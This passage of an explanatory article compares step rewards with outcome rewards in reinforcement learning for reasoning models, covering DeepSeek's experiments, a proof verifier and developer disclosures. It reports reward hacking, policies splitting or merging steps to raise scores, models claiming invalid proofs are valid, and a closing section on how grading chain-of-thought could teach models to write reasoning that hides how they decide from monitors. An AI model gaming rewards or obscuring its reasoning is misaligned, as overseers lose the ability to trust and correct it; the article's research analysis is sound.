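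Qu and colleagues explain the transfer by *stitching*. When given a partial solution, the model learns to finish from a promising position. It often restates or reconsiders earlier steps along the way, and this teaches it to succeed from positions closer to the start. Without a partial solution, it then only has to reach one of those positions. When the team told the model not to repeat or refer to the partial solution, it solved more problems when given one but did worse without one, as expected if stitching explains the transfer.

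The last two rows are evidence against the idea that easy problems prepare a model for hard ones. Adding 1,000 easy problems to outcome training cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2%. The team calls this *ray interference*, in which updates favour problems that already produce rewards and can hold back progress on the rest. In a smaller test with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem helped slightly, while an unrelated one slowed learning.

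### Dense rewards or borrowed knowledge

Zhang separates methods that divide credit for an outcome among the actions behind it from methods that supply a related signal, such as distillation. SRL and on-policy distillation belong in the second category. Their scores carry information about what an expert or teacher would write, which no division of the outcome reward could provide. A comparison with outcome training therefore varies both how often the model gets a reward and how much it learns about the solution.

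A fairer test would give both methods the same outside information. The comparison between SRL and R³ comes closest to this, and the two performed almost equally well. POPE also shows that a partial solution can help without any step scores. Dense rewards may still use the information more efficiently, but these experiments don't show that they are necessary for solving the hardest problems.

The opposite test would give dense scores without much new knowledge. The mathematics pair with the JustRL teacher comes close, because that teacher is a version of the student already trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation raised the student's pass@1 but lowered its pass@1,024 from 87.5% to 85.0%. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that the wider reach seen elsewhere depends on what the teacher knows.

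However, a model can't always use a solution it is given. Imitating full solutions lowered contest scores in both *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* and *POPE*, while methods that let the model write its own continuation raised them. Qu and colleagues expect this advantage to disappear when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, and it may then have to train on the solution directly.

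These methods all need a solution, an answer or a teacher with more knowledge than the student, so they are hard to use on problems that nobody has solved. Outcome rewards don't have this limit when a program can check a solution without a reference solution, as Lean does for formal proofs. But the model then has to produce its first correct solution without help.

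## What DeepSeek and other laboratories report about step rewards

Most of the experiments so far trained models with fewer than ten billion parameters. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has reported on step rewards at small and very large scale. In February 2024 it found that step rewards helped. By January 2025 it had dropped them from the training of its main reasoning model, and in November 2025 it described a model that writes proofs and was trained against a learned verifier.

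### A small comparison that favoured step scores

*DeepSeekMath* compared a PRM with a reward model that scored only finished solutions, using each with GRPO to train a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training with the PRM gave better results on both benchmarks, but the paper shows the gap only in a chart, without exact numbers.

Both rewards came from learned models, so the comparison doesn't show how a PRM would compare with a program that checks answers. Online rejection fine-tuning, another method in the chart, did use an answer check, and GRPO beat it. But that method reinforces every correct solution equally and never penalises a wrong one, so the two methods differed in more than the source of the reward.

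The main run used a 7-billion-parameter model and about 144,000 questions. It raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Training improved the accuracy of a majority vote but not pass@k. The team concluded that training had made correct answers more common among the model's outputs without improving its fundamental capabilities. Yue and colleagues argued something similar a year later.

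The team built the reward model's training set as in *Math-Shepherd*, but its description of the run behind that result doesn't say whether the policy received step scores or one score per solution. If the policy received step scores, this is an early case in which they failed to widen the range of problems a model could solve. The team suspected the data, because it had reused questions from fine-tuning and sampled solutions in the ordinary way. It proposed trying unfamiliar questions and tree search.

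### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without them

In a much larger experiment, Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model with 671 billion parameters. They rewarded the model for correct answers, which a program checked, and for putting its reasoning inside the right tags. Its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team used no learned reward model for outcomes or steps in reasoning tasks.

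Their list of unsuccessful attempts includes PRMs, for three reasons:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training pipeline.

Guo and colleagues add that their failures don't mean PRMs can't work. They found PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the extra computation. They give no accuracies, model sizes or run lengths for these trials, so nobody outside the company can check this judgement. The one case of reward hacking they document involves a different kind of reward model, one that scored helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while the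 policy got worse at competitive programming.

The judgement still deserves some weight because these researchers knew the method well. Peiyi Wang, first author of *Math-Shepherd*, is one of two people the DeepSeek paper credits with showing that outcome rewards alone produce long chains of reasoning.

R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) improved greatly without step rewards. Step rewards might still have improved it further, and a gain in pass@1 is little evidence of whether the model reaches behaviours the base model rarely produces.

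Scale also complicates comparison with the smaller experiments, because a result about step rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy may not hold for a model 400 times larger. In early trials with outcome rewards, Guo and colleagues saw no meaningful gains on AIME from models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. But a later run on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version, so size was not the whole explanation.

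### A verifier for whole proofs

The R1 team left proofs out of its training data because it had no good way to judge them. A proof has no final answer to check against a reference. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem and reports that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and then judge them valid.

DeepSeek first trained a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof gets 0. Experts scored sample proofs written for a pool of 17,503 contest problems, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

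This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. Adding its judgement to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the scores did not change.

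The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof writer, which had to produce a proof and an assessment of it. For a correctly formatted response, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score that the writer gives its own proof, and $m$ is the quality of the self-assessment. The values of $m$ below are examples.

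| Response | $s$ | $s'$ | $m$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal error, claimed correct | 0 | 1 | any | 0 |
| Fatal error, admitted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Minor gap, claimed correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Minor gap, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Complete proof, recognised as such | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The verifier has to examine a proof's steps to score it, but the policy receives only one reward for the whole response. If every proof in a group has a fatal error, the rewards differ only because of the self-assessments. Training on that group can teach the model to report that a proof is wrong, but it can't teach the model which attempt came closest to being correct.

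As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the team retrained the verifier on new proofs. It labelled these by having the verifier analyse each proof many times and using the meta-verifier to confirm the faults found. If the analyses were independent, a verifier that notices a fault one time in ten would notice it at least once in 64 analyses 99.9% of the time. Analyses by one model are not fully independent, though, and a fault that the model can't recognise will go unnoticed in all of them. In the last two rounds this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the team reports that the labels it spot-checked agreed well with expert judgement.

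The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the proofs, which came from a search that began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues compare the model with other companies' systems but not with the same model trained on a different reward, so it is unclear from the scores how much the verifier contributed during training or whether step-level credit would have helped.

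### The objections in the light of later results

Later experiments largely support R1's objection that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Ding and colleagues' results depended heavily on where they cut the responses, and policies in other experiments learned to merge or split steps when doing so increased their reward. Scoring every token, as PRIME does, removes the need for step boundaries, but a single token is seldom good or bad by itself. Steps are easier to define for agents, whose actions naturally divide an episode, but nobody has found an equally natural unit for general reasoning.

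The objection about judging a step has weakened the most. Even before R1, the supply of labels was no longer an obstacle. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes generating 1.5 million step labels from the MATH training questions without annotators. However, its evaluation used the resulting PRMs for voting among solutions, which gives little evidence of how well they would work as rewards.

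Label quality was the harder problem. Human labels contain errors too, and *DeepSeekMath* cites an estimate that about 20% of those in PRM800K are wrong. But on *ProcessBench*, o1-mini, given only a prompt, found errors far better than any PRM in the comparison. The automatic labels in DeepSeek's own proof project also suggest that models can judge reasoning well, though those labels apply to whole proofs.

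Long reasoning traces remain difficult to judge. Guo and colleagues point out that a model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote earlier, so it is hard to predict the final result from a partial response. They made this argument against PPO's value network, but it applies equally to a PRM that predicts success. Reasoning State Propagation tries to address this problem by giving its PRM a separate estimate for repairs, and has so far been tested on a 4-billion-parameter model.

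Of the three objections, reward hacking has the strongest evidence, although the claim that it happens "inevitably" is too strong. Every run in which Cheng and colleagues used step scores alone eventually collapsed. But Zhang and colleagues trained stably without answer checks, and Setlur and colleagues used a fixed PAV for 10,000 updates without the collapse they had seen when rewarding values.

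Those successes came from much smaller runs than the one DeepSeek had in mind. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates with 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses. The Gemma run with the PAV used about 320,000. A policy that samples 17 times as many responses has far more chances to find a weakness in the scorer. None of the published runs with step scores discussed here comes near R1-Zero's scale.

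The compute that retraining needs depends on the design. PRIME updates its reward model on outcomes that training already produces. DeepSeek later retrained a learned verifier repeatedly, accepting the overhead it had cited against PRMs, because proofs offered no reward that needed less compute. The judge that Fan and colleagues used took little compute to run, whereas labelling data for a PAV may take more compute than a single run saves. R1's conclusion about overhead therefore applies to the PRMs that DeepSeek tried, but not to every kind of step score.

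### What developers disclose

DeepSeek's papers specify their rewards in unusual detail. The table also includes an OpenAI system card, a document that accompanies a model's release and mostly covers safety.

| System | Reward for reasoning tasks | What receives the score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, 1.3B comparison | learned reward model | whole solutions or single steps |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | answer check and format check | whole response |
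| DeepSeek-R1 | the same, plus a reward for consistent language | whole response |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | learned verifier following a written rubric | whole proof and self-assessment |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | not specified in the card's description of training | not specified |

A rubric reward comes from a model that marks a response against a written guide. Shao and colleagues publish the full guide for one such reward in DeepSeekMath-V2. Even if a rubric lists the steps that a good solution needs, a single total score for the response doesn't assign credit to individual steps.

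In the 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI writes that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning and can produce a long internal chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. That description fits rewards for final answers, for steps or for both. The models' benchmark scores don't show which rewards OpenAI used either, since R1-Zero reached high scores without step rewards.

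OpenAI has since said, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This rules out an ordinary PRM that reads and scores the chain of thought, but OpenAI may still score the steps of the solution that the model presents to the user.

### Scoring reasoning that overseers also read

OpenAI's restriction conflicts with the purpose of a PRM, which is to reward the reasoning itself. The concern is that a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reveals how it reached its decision. OpenAI argues in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that reading a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs, but that changes in training might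 undermine this. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would extend such monitoring, which had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs.

Developers can break such a rule by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had access to the chain of thought during some of its recent models' training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had made the models harder to monitor.

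R1's training included no step scores, but it rewarded some properties of the reasoning text. Guo and colleagues added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language, because the model mixed English and Chinese. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced programming performance. Their safety reward model also scored the entire response, including the reasoning, while their helpfulness model scored only the final summary to interfere less with the reasoning.

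An outcome reward reinforces bad reasoning whenever the answer happens to be right, which was part of the safety argument for process supervision in 2023. Shao and colleagues add that open problems have no known answer, so a person or a program has to judge the argument itself. Their reward also favours honesty about errors. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof receives 0.24 if it admits the flaw and nothing if it claims success. This works only if the verifier can find the flaw, because a model that confidently claims success receives full marks when its error goes undetected.

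Developers can get some of both benefits by grading the finished solution but not the chain of thought. DeepSeek's verifier receives the problem and the proof, but not the reasoning that preceded the proof, and the reward in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* likewise ignores the model's scratch section. The separation may be imperfect, since the same network writes both texts and rewarding one could affect the other. Grading only the solution also gives up much of what step rewards were meant to do for rare solutions. A reasoning model does most of its searching in the chain of thought, so a grader given only the finished proof can't reward a promising idea that the model tried and abandoned.

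Rollouts, which *VinePPO* uses to assign credit, are another way to avoid the conflict. No grader reads the reasoning, so a convincing step earns no reward unless it helps the model solve the problem. But if the model almost never solves a problem, rollouts can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. A judge still could, but only by reading the reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from its graders.
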